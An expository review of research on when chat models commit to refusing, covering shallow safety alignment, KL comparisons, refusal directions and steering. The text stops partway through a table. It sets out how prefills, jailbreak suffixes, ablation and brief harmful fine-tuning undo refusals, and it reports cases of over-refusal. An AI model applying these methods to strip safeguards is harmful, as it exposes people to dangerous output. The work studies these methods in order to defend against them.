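# When a Language Model Commits to Refusing and Whether It Can Change Course

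## How a reply is produced and what it means to commit

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer users and to turn some requests down. A refusal is a reply that declines a request on grounds of harm or policy. The model produces a reply piece by piece, and at each piece the reply could in principle still go either way. Researchers have therefore tried to find when a reply becomes bound to end in refusal or compliance, and whether anything can change the outcome after that. Words like "decide" and "commit" are shorthand here, since the model only computes a series of probabilities over what comes next.

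### Tokens, layers and the chat template

The pieces are called tokens: words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might follow. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this kind of training, the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. For a text of three tokens:

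P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

To write a reply, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It can pick greedily, always taking the most probable token, or draw at random according to the probabilities. When it draws at random, a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. The number of reply tokens already written is the generation depth. Ordinary generation never removes a token, so if a reply opens with "Sure", that word influences every later token.

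A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, and passes an updated list to the next layer. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's activations at the last position. Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model that is the main subject of Kazei (2026), *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, has 28 layers, 2,048 numbers per position and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Locating where a model commits means identifying both a layer and a position in the text. For example, a sign of refusal may be present halfway through the layers at the last token of the prompt, before the reply has begun.

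A model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template converts the list of messages into this sequence, adding special tokens to mark who is speaking. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, stresses that even a chat-trained model only continues the sequence. The assistant header is the set of template tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. Without it, the model may continue writing the user's message.

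Because the reply is whatever follows the header, a developer can write its first words. The model continues from this text, called a prefill, as if it had written the text itself. In an example from Hugging Face, a developer who wants an answer in JSON, a format for structured data, supplies the opening bracket and the first field name, and the model fills in the rest. An attacker can use a prefill to begin the reply to a harmful request with cooperative words.

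### How training teaches refusal

Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with more questions about capitals. Refusal comes largely from later training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) names three usual methods for this training.

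In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations and train the model to predict the replies. They leave the user's words out of the training error, so the model learns to write replies rather than user messages. To teach refusal, they pair a harmful request with a written refusal, and training raises the probability of each token in that refusal.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole replies. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions, ask people which of two replies is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their answers. The language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Where people preferred a refusal, refusals become more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate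 reward model. It widens the gap in probability between the preferred reply and the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this training.

RLHF and DPO both restrain the model from drifting too far from its starting point, and the usual gauge of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

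The KL divergence between the trained model's next-token probabilities and the starting model's is zero when the two are identical. Suppose the trained model begins its reply with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while the starting model begins with each half the time. The divergence at that position is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Researchers can compute the divergence at each position to see where in a reply training changed the model's predictions.

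These methods give a model little practice in changing course. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write training examples do not naturally write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so the reward model rarely has one to penalize. This is one explanation for shallow alignment, in which safety training changes the model's word choices mainly in the first few tokens of a reply.

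The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, usually as judged by another language model. Over-refusal is the opposite failure, refusing a harmless request. In Lambert's example, a user wanted to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a running program, and received a lecture on harming living beings. Over-refusal needs to be measured separately because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

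### Reading and changing the activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's internal activations. To build one for refusal, a researcher records the activations for many requests, labels each request by whether the model went on to refuse, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. High accuracy alone does not show that the probe detects refusal. Kazei, who studies refusals of unanswerable questions rather than harmful ones, compares each probe with classifiers given only the question. A probe that does no better than these classifiers may be picking up only the topic, or a year mentioned in the text.

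Other tools change the activations. Some use a refusal direction, which is a direction in the activations whose strength tracks, and partly controls, refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds one with a common method, subtracting the average activation over harmless prompts from the average over harmful ones. Steering adds a multiple of that direction r to the activation h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αr. A positive α pushes towards refusal and a negative one away from it. Ablation deletes something from the activations. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) deletes the part of h that lies along the refusal direction. With r scaled to length one, h becomes h − (r·h)r.

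### Three senses of "committed"

Saying that a model has committed to refusing can mean that the outcome is predictable, that it resists interference, or that it is settled. Testing each claim requires a separate experiment.

The weakest claim is that the outcome is predictable, meaning that a probe can already predict from the activations how the reply will end. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a model may not use the information a probe can decode. For example, a probe might respond to the word "explosives" in the prompt. It would predict well because requests with that word usually end in refusal, even if the model's refusal depends on something else. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) therefore tests separately whether information can be decoded and whether the model uses it.

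An outcome is resistant if the reply still ends as it would have without intervention when researchers steer or ablate the activations. A claim of resistance is only as strong as the interventions used to test it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) distinguishes adding a direction in a single pass through the network from adding it at every generated token, and failure with one method does not imply failure with the other. Timing also matters. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the step at which it starts steering models towards step-by-step reasoning. In a study of refusal, the step after which steering stopped working would estimate when the model had committed.

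An intervention can also change a model's internal state without changing the outcome. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's preference between two answers as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the log-odds of refusing are 4, the probability of refusal is about 98%. An intervention that lowers them to 3 leaves the probability at about 95%, so the model still refuses nearly every time.

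To find where a model commits to refusing or complying, researchers fix the text up to some point and have the model write the rest many times, sampling tokens at random. The commitment point is the earliest position from which nearly all of these continuations end the same way.

An invented case shows that an outcome can be predictable, settled or resistant to intervention without being all three. A user asks how to open a locked car without the key. At the assistant header, a probe predicts refusal, and it is right eight times in ten on requests of this kind, so the outcome is fairly predictable. But when a researcher samples ten replies to this particular request, five refuse and five explain the method, so the outcome is not settled. Suppose one reply then reaches "I can't help", and all ten continuations sampled from there refuse. The outcome is now settled, but it may still not be resistant.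 When the researcher ablates the refusal direction for the remaining tokens, the model goes on to describe how locksmiths open the car. An unsettled outcome can also resist a particular intervention. Back at the header, steering along a badly chosen direction might leave the even split unchanged.

### Finding the commitment point

Suppose the researcher takes one refusing reply to the locked-car request, cuts it at four successive places and samples ten continuations from each.

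| Text fixed so far | Refusals out of 10 | Estimated refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant header only | 5 | 0.5 |
| Header, then "I" | 6 | 0.6 |
| Header, then "I can't help" | 10 | 1.0 |
| Header, then "I can't help you get into" | 10 | 1.0 |

The commitment point is the third cut, after "I can't help", because it is the earliest cut from which the continuations agree, and they still agree at the next one. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls a token a forking token if replacing it leads to a very different outcome, and there is one somewhere between "I" and "help". Cutting after every token would show which token it is.

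Yamaguchi and colleagues reason that a model without a thinking stage has to decide whether to refuse at the boundary between prompt and reply, because its first token is already part of the answer. The model in the top row has fixed only the odds of refusing at that boundary. The random draw of the next few tokens then determines whether it refuses.

The step from 5 to 6 is too small to mean anything, because with ten draws the standard error of a rate near one half is about 0.16. Even ten refusals out of ten would occur about one time in twenty if the true refusal rate were 74%. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, apply the same procedure to deception and draw 50 continuations from each prefix. They count a change between neighbouring sentences as a commitment only if the rate moves by more than 0.3, roughly three standard errors. They first look for the earliest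 prefix with a rate above one half. In the table that would be the second row, where refusal becomes more likely than not but is not yet nearly certain.

Agreement among the continuations also has to last through later cuts. In work on mathematics and logic problems, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found it necessary to separate a confident guess that the model later drops from the answer it keeps. If the counts had been 5, 10, 6, 10, the second cut would not qualify, because the count fell afterward. When every possible continuation of a prefix ends in refusal, the true refusal rate cannot fall as the reply continues. A fall therefore means that the ten refusals were partly due to chance, that the reply took a rare turn, or that somebody inserted text the model would not have produced.

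The sampling has to be random because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a greedy rerun from any point in a greedily written reply reproduces the same remaining words. Ten greedy reruns would agree at every cut, even at the header, and would not show where the model commits. The commitment point therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, and a higher temperature gives unlikely continuations more chances. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes a safeguard for sampling at higher temperatures, which is to write the opening greedily, check whether it is a refusal, and sample freely only if it is not.

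### Settle early or stay revisable

One option for a developer is to have the model settle safety before the reply starts, so that for a harmful request the count is already ten out of ten at the assistant header. This takes little compute and produces no harmful text, but it makes safety depend heavily on a single moment. A prefill or an unlucky draw can get the reply past that point without a refusal, and some requests look innocent until the answer is partly written. Models that write hidden reasoning before the answer have more room to decide first, though that reasoning is also generated and can lead to either refusing or complying.

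The other option is to keep the outcome open to revision, so that the model can break off an answer it has begun. Qi and colleagues call the ability to recover from a harmful start deep safety alignment. By the time the model recovers, however, the user may have read the harmful part, and each added chance to stop is also a chance to stop a harmless answer. The model can also revise in the wrong direction, abandoning a sound refusal and complying. A developer would like refusals to hold once begun, but would like at least one of the ten continuations from every point in a harmful answer to stop.

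## Llama 2 and Gemma: safety training that changes mostly the first words

In June 2024, Qi and colleagues measured how far into a reply safety training affects what a model writes. They used models from two open families, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Both companies had released the base model alongside the chat model, so the team could compare a model before and after safety training. Much of the later work on refusal builds on this paper, and the machine-learning conference ICLR named it one of three Outstanding Papers in 2025.

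The test requests came from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so a reply graded 4 counted as safe even if it contained some dangerous content.

### Stock openings

Each chat model usually refused with the same few opening words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". To test the effect of these openings alone, the team prefilled them in the base models' replies and let the models write the rest.

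| Opening supplied | Harmful replies, Llama 2 base | Harmful replies, Gemma base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat models scored 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) without a supplied opening, so five words of refusal brought a base model close to a safety-trained one. Pretraining text contains many refusals, and a base model given the start of one tends to finish it. "I apologize" alone has a weaker effect, perhaps because an apology can also introduce an answer.

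Safety training could therefore get nearly all of this measured safety by making a few opening words very likely, without changing how the model continues a harmful answer once one has begun. The experiment shows only that this is possible. To see whether Meta's and Google's training had worked this way, the team had to compare the models position by position.

### Where the chat model differs from its base

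For this comparison Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers, which they obtained from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards removed, one for each of the 330 requests. They fed each request x, together with the first k − 1 tokens of its answer, to both the chat model and the base model. They then computed the KL divergence between the two predictions for token k:

D(P_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁))

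In both families the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

Low divergence at later tokens of a harmful answer means that once the answer is under way, the chat model predicts the next word much as a model without safety training would. The same result on a refusal would be harmless, since both models would carry on refusing.

The early peak also appears in chat training more generally. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) had already found that chat training matters most for early tokens and mainly affects style, such as transitions and disclaimers. *Nudging* (2024), which included models of up to 70 billion parameters, found that base and chat models disagree mostly where the base model is unsure. The base model gave its top choice a probability below one half at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where chat training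 had made a marked difference.

Base models' predictions are least certain at the start of a reply. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that base Llama models gave to each successive token in prewritten refusals and harmful answers. In both, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, and the paper develops this finding into a theory of why alignment ends up shallow. Part of the KL peak therefore occurs because training has the most to change at the beginning of a reply.

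### Blocking only the first token

A short calculation by Qi and colleagues shows what this kind of training can leave undone. Let h be a harmful answer, h₁ its first token and h₍>1₎ everything after that. Then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₍>1₎ | x, h₁)

If training pushes the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1, the product is 0 and the model never produces the answer on its own. It would look perfectly safe in a test that only sends requests and reads replies. But a person who prefills h₁ replaces the first factor with 1, which makes the product 1.

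Repeated sampling can have the same effect, but it takes more attempts. If, for example, training cut the first factor to 0.01 and left the second at 0.9, a single reply would be harmful with probability 0.009, and at least one of 50 replies would be harmful with probability 1 − 0.991⁵⁰, or about 36%. In a real test that varied the sampling settings and kept the worst reply to each request, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests. Some automated attacks also try to raise the first factor by searching for prompt text that makes a cooperative opening more likely.

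To measure the second factor, the team prefilled the first k tokens of the harmful answers and let the chat models continue. With nothing prefilled, the rate of harmful answers was near zero. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it rose to 42.1% after five tokens, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after twenty and 57.0% after forty. Most of the rise came within the first five tokens, as the KL peak would suggest.

The curve also levels off far below 100%. When the reply began with forty tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of continuations failed to earn the top grade for harm. When it began with "I apologize, but I cannot", about 98% of the base Llama model's continuations were not harmful. By these figures, a refusal opening constrains the rest of the reply more than a harmful one does. However, neither figure identifies a commitment point. An average of 57% could mean that every request succeeds a little more than half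 the time, or that some almost always succeed and others almost never do. A researcher would have to sample many continuations for each request to find out which is true.

### Undoing refusal in six updates

Fine-tuning gave a second line of evidence. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

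The speed follows from the formula for the training error on a token, −log P(token). A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.7, and one at 0.001 has an error of 6.9. A safety-trained model gives the first word of a harmful answer a very low probability, so the error and the resulting correction are largest at the first few tokens. Compared with the original chat model, the fine-tuned model's predictions had changed most at those same tokens.

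Training on harmless data did some of the same damage. Ten updates on a dataset of conversation summaries raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 22.1%, and after more than 600 updates it was 25.5%. The team suspects that the openings are again responsible. Chat training makes a model very likely to start a harmless answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the summaries begin without one. Training on them might therefore make large corrections to the first few tokens, which weaken the refusal openings too. The team did not test this hypothesis separately.

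If the damage begins at the first tokens, protecting them should prevent much of it. The team wrote a new training objective to do so. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of every token in the training answer. The constrained objective multiplies the push at position t by a weight

w = 2σ(β [log P_chat(yₜ) − log P_new(yₜ)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here P_chat is the probability that the original chat model gives the token, P_new is the probability under the model in training, and β sets how strict the constraint is at that position. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the new model makes the token more likely than the original did, w shrinks and training raises the token's probability less strongly. When a token is ten times as likely as it was originally, w is 0.89 if β is 0.1, 0.48 if β is 0.5, and 0.02 if β is 2. The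 team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 from the sixth onwards. This let the model learn new material almost freely, as long as the openings of its replies stayed close to the original model's.

With the constraint, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 4.6% of requests after the same harmful fine-tuning, compared with 88.9% without it. For Gemma, the rate was 1.9% instead of 81.6%. In fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the constraint lowered Llama's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4% but did not lower Gemma's.

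Varying β showed that protecting the opening mattered. With a weak setting of 0.1 at every position, 86.2% of Llama's replies were harmful. Raising it to a strict setting of 2 at every position reduced this to 0.5%, but the model learned harmless tasks less well, and its accuracy in mathematics fell to 2.1%.

The result also depends on making the first ten updates smaller than usual. Without this slow start, the share of harmful replies was 29.1% instead of 4.6%. That fits the formula, since w begins at 1 and a handful of ordinary updates is enough to undo refusal. The slow start did not help by itself, as the share was still 89.4% when it was combined with ordinary fine-tuning.

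Other work suggests that protecting the first five tokens is not enough. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) tested the constrained objective on Llama-2-7B against a different fine-tuning attack, one that uses only harmless questions, and still obtained harmful answers 92.11% of the time.

*No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports what is effectively the reverse test, in which harmfully fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat were given the beginning of a refusal written by the original model. Even with 50 tokens of refusal supplied, the fine-tuned models produced unsafe content about half as often as they did with no opening. If harmful fine-tuning changed only the first words, restoring them should have restored safety, as supplying them very nearly did for the base models. The requests and the judge differed from those of Qi and colleagues, so the percentages are not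 directly comparable, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Fine-tuning seems to change the first tokens fastest, but to change later ones as well.

### Where training acted and where the decision forms

The KL divergence shows where training changed the model's predictions, but the computation behind a changed prediction can happen earlier in the text, so the peak is not necessarily where the model decides. Leong and colleagues looked for that computation in the original Llama-2-7B-Chat by copying activations from a harmful request into the processing of a nearly identical harmless one and noting which copies brought the refusal back. Information about harm had reached the template tokens at the end of the prompt by about the fourteenth layer, before the model had written any of its reply, and it first shows in the text at the reply's first word.

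The early peak in Llama 2 and Gemma results from how their developers trained them, and other training can move it. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama on examples that switch from a harmful answer to a refusal, the divergence at later tokens rose well above its previous level. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models to write a short assessment and an explicit decision before each reply, and the effect of training was concentrated in that passage.

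### Newer and larger models

Llama 2 and Gemma were small models even in 2024, and developers have changed their safety training methods since. Researchers have repeated the prefill test far more widely than the KL comparison. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, prefilled six tokens in nine open models. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack success rate ranged from 17.7% for a larger Llama 2 to 95.4% for a Mistral model, a wide spread for models of the same generation.

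How the researchers counted success mattered almost as much. For Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 22.9% when a trained judge assessed the replies and 73.1% when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The second method can count replies as successes even if they neither refuse nor give a harmful answer.

That caution also applies to the steepest recorded drops in refusal rates. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled harmful answers and searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. After 25 prefilled tokens, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, which they describe as more deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 prefilled tokens.

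The largest survey, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), found that all 50 open models tested were vulnerable, with no general benefit from size. However, gpt-oss and one version of Qwen3-Next resisted better when the prefill came at the start of their reasoning.

These results show that some models released after Llama 2 still have a weakness at the start of the reply. They do not show that safety training still changes mainly the first few tokens, because training could change a model's predictions throughout the reply and still leave it vulnerable to a prefill. Testing that requires the KL comparison, which needs next-token probabilities from both the base model and the finished one. Outsiders cannot run it on Claude Sonnet 4 because Anthropic has not released the base model.

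## Inside the network: which layers and positions carry the decision

Researchers looking for the computation behind a refusal have mostly studied the prompt, because a model that answers directly does much of that computation before the first word of its reply.

### A single refusal direction

Much of this research builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), which covers 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The team ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations h at the template tokens that follow the user's text. For each of these positions i and each layer l, they subtracted one average from the other:

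r(i, l) = mean of h(i, l) over harmful instructions − mean of h(i, l) over harmless instructions

A model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidate directions. The team tested each one on 32 more instructions of each kind. They kept the direction that best removed refusal when ablated and best caused it when added, as long as it changed little else.

Ablating the chosen direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

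Arditi and colleagues added the direction at a single layer, but they ablated it at every layer and every token position, including those of the reply. The ablation therefore shows that a model needs the direction somewhere to refuse, but not where. In terms of the three senses of commitment, it shows that refusals are not resistant to this intervention, but it does not test when a refusal becomes predictable or settled.

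Some refusals persisted after ablation. When the team built the ablation into Llama-2-7B's parameters, the attack success rate was 79.9% without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) but only 22.6% with the default one. For a Qwen model of the same size, the system prompt made little difference. The team also warned that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that the direction itself might represent harm or danger.

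### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the difference between the average activations for the two groups mixes harmfulness with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens after the instruction.

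At the end of the instruction, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last token of the prompt, requests clustered by the model's response, so a harmful request that it would answer lay closer to the harmless ones. The last prompt token therefore predicts refusal, while the end of the instruction mainly carries information about harm. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions, which means they were nearly perpendicular.

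Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers used another test to distinguish the two directions' effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not. For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction pushed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which is the wrong judgement but sounds more like a refusal.

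Replication has been mixed. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) flipped 33% of answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by adding a harm direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, an initial effect of 23% disappeared in a rerun that included a control with random directions of the same size.

Harm recognition and refusal also seem to occur in different layers. *How Models Say No* (COAI Research, 2026) reports that probes on the 24-layer gpt-oss-20b distinguish harmful from benign content with 91% accuracy by layer 7, but the model consolidates its refusal only around layer 20. The researchers also identified internal features that were active only on harmful prompts. Removing these features eliminated refusal, but injecting them into harmless prompts had no effect. Recognizing harm therefore appears necessary but not sufficient for refusal in this model.

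The starting point of that 13-layer gap is somewhat uncertain, because a probe can score well by detecting vocabulary alone. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from over-refusals. It was highly accurate from the first layer, and they suspect it had picked up differences in wording between the datasets.

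A multilingual model provides evidence that does not depend on knowing which layer recognizes harm. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* examines Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages that refuses harmful requests more reliably in English. At layer 11 of 19, the harm direction in English is nearly the same as in the five Indian languages tested, with a cosine of about 0.9. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. So the model can represent a request in Tamil as harmful and still answer it.

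Attacks can interfere with either stage. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. *HARC* (2026) reports that successful jailbreaks suppress one signal or the other before the model generates its first token. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to comply with harmful requests caused little change in their harmfulness signal.

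### From the harmful word to the end of the prompt

Leong and colleagues had traced harm information to Llama 2's template tokens by copying activations between matched requests. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same technique, causal tracing, on Qwen2.5-3B to map how this information travels through the prompt. For example, they copied activations from a question about how to make a bomb into one about how to make a cake, one position and three consecutive layers at a time, and checked whether the model then refused to answer the cake question.

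Across 40 such pairs, copying at the harmful word itself worked from the earliest layers, as expected, since this more or less swaps one word for the other. Outside that word, the effect was strongest in the middle layers at the tokens immediately after it. The effect then weakened and shifted to deeper layers over the following tokens, but partly recovered at the last token of the prompt. The team calls this path through positions and layers the refusal trajectory.

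Hu and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its refusal just after the harmful word. But the copied activations may only carry the information that the request is about a bomb, with the decision to refuse made in later layers. In the bomb request, the token after the harmful word is the question mark, which is also the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found information about harm rather than refusal. The experiment shows that these activations can make the model refuse the cake request, but not that the model has committed to refusing by the question mark. Researchers could test this by copying activations from harmful requests that the model answers. If those activations caused refusals just as often, they would be carrying information about harm rather than a decision to refuse.

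Whichever reading is right, the early signal is difficult for an attacker to erase. These models process text from left to right, so text added after the harmful words cannot change the activations at those words. It can only affect what later positions take from them. Arditi and colleagues saw this in a small Qwen model with one attack suffix, a string of odd characters appended to the request. The suffix reduced the refusal direction at the last token to about the level of a harmless request. It did so by shifting the attention of the heads that contributed most to refusal from the instruction to the suffix. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Hu and colleagues built a detector that uses activations from many positions. It caught over 85% of prompts with such suffixes, with its threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of harmless requests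 chosen to look alarming.

By the end of the prompt, the information has passed into a narrow channel. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use there with the participation ratio, computed from the variances λ along the activations' principal axes:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten axes and 1 if it all lies along one axis. It was 8.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, 12.8 for gpt-oss-20b and 14.7 for OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, at the template token where the prompt ends and the reply begins. In the three models other than gpt-oss, it was above 33 at ordinary words. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers at each position, so its activations at the template token use only a tiny part of the available space.

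This helps explain why a single direction found at a template token can control so much. But the narrowness alone is not evidence of a decision, because the token is identical in every prompt, and its activations would probably vary less than those of ordinary words even in a model that never refused anything.

The same work also tests which information about the request affects refusal at this token. In OLMo-3, swapping only the moral content between two matched requests reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24% of its effect on refusal. A single harm cue accounted for about as much of the refusal effect as the whole range of moral content did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal. A model can therefore represent what is wrong with a request in fair detail but base its refusal on very little of that information.

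### How late in the network refusal can change

A tuned lens can track a refusal through the layers. It uses a small translator, trained separately for each layer, to predict the model's final output from that layer's activations. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. For open-ended questions, the probability of a refusal's first token rose gradually from about layer 11, and it rose further for questions that the model usually refused.

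The models almost never refused the same questions in multiple-choice form. The probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, while the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero. This happened even for questions that Llama had refused in most of ten open-ended attempts. The instruction to answer with a letter contributed more to this effect than the list of options did. Disabling ten attention heads that promote the answer letters in Llama raised the probability of the refusal token from under 1% to about 5%. Competition from the letters therefore explains part of the suppression, but probably not all of it.

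The tuned lens measures only predictability. It also tracks only the first token, typically "I", which can begin a helpful answer too. Hu and colleagues encountered this problem when some of their copied activations produced "I'm happy" instead of "I'm sorry".

Testing whether refusal resists change requires intervening at different layers. In gpt-oss-20b, COAI Research suppressed and induced refusal most effectively at layers 12 to 17. Steering was less effective at later layers and had no effect at the final one. Applying the standard chat template also made steering much less effective, so experiments that leave it out may overstate how easily refusal changes in practice.

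*Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports a similar decline with depth in Sarvam-30B. For harmful requests that the model would otherwise have answered, adding the harm direction at every generation step produced refusals in 93% of cases at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that the model commits around layers 11 and 12.

Another of its experiments makes that doubtful. In the last layer, attention pushes against refusal, and when its output was halved, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little loss of fluency. The outcome was evidently still open to change there, seven layers after the supposed commitment. A late addition may fail because few layers remain to act on it. It may also be too weak, since the difference between refusing and complying activations is about six times as large at the last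 layer as at layer 11.

The effect also depends on how long the intervention lasts. When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass, the log-probability of a refusal token rose by 1.7 at that layer, a more than fivefold increase in probability. The gain shrank to 0.6 by layer 14 and disappeared by the output. Reapplying the direction at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had been answering, and only 4% of harmless ones. With a random direction of equal size, the refusal rate was about 13%.

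The model's refusal thus builds up over many tokens, and its compliance resists a brief push but not a sustained one. But Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a refusal word may have been almost impossible at the position tested only because the model had not yet reached its answer. Nobody has shown that the contrast holds in a model that answers directly.

The latest successful reversals in a model that answers directly come from Zhong and Li (2026), *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They extracted a "compliant persona" direction by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant and under opposite instructions. They added it at layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model on 313 harmful requests.

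| Intervention | Refused | Answered | Incoherent or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% |
| Persona, then ablated at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Persona, then ablated at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
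| Persona, with a random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

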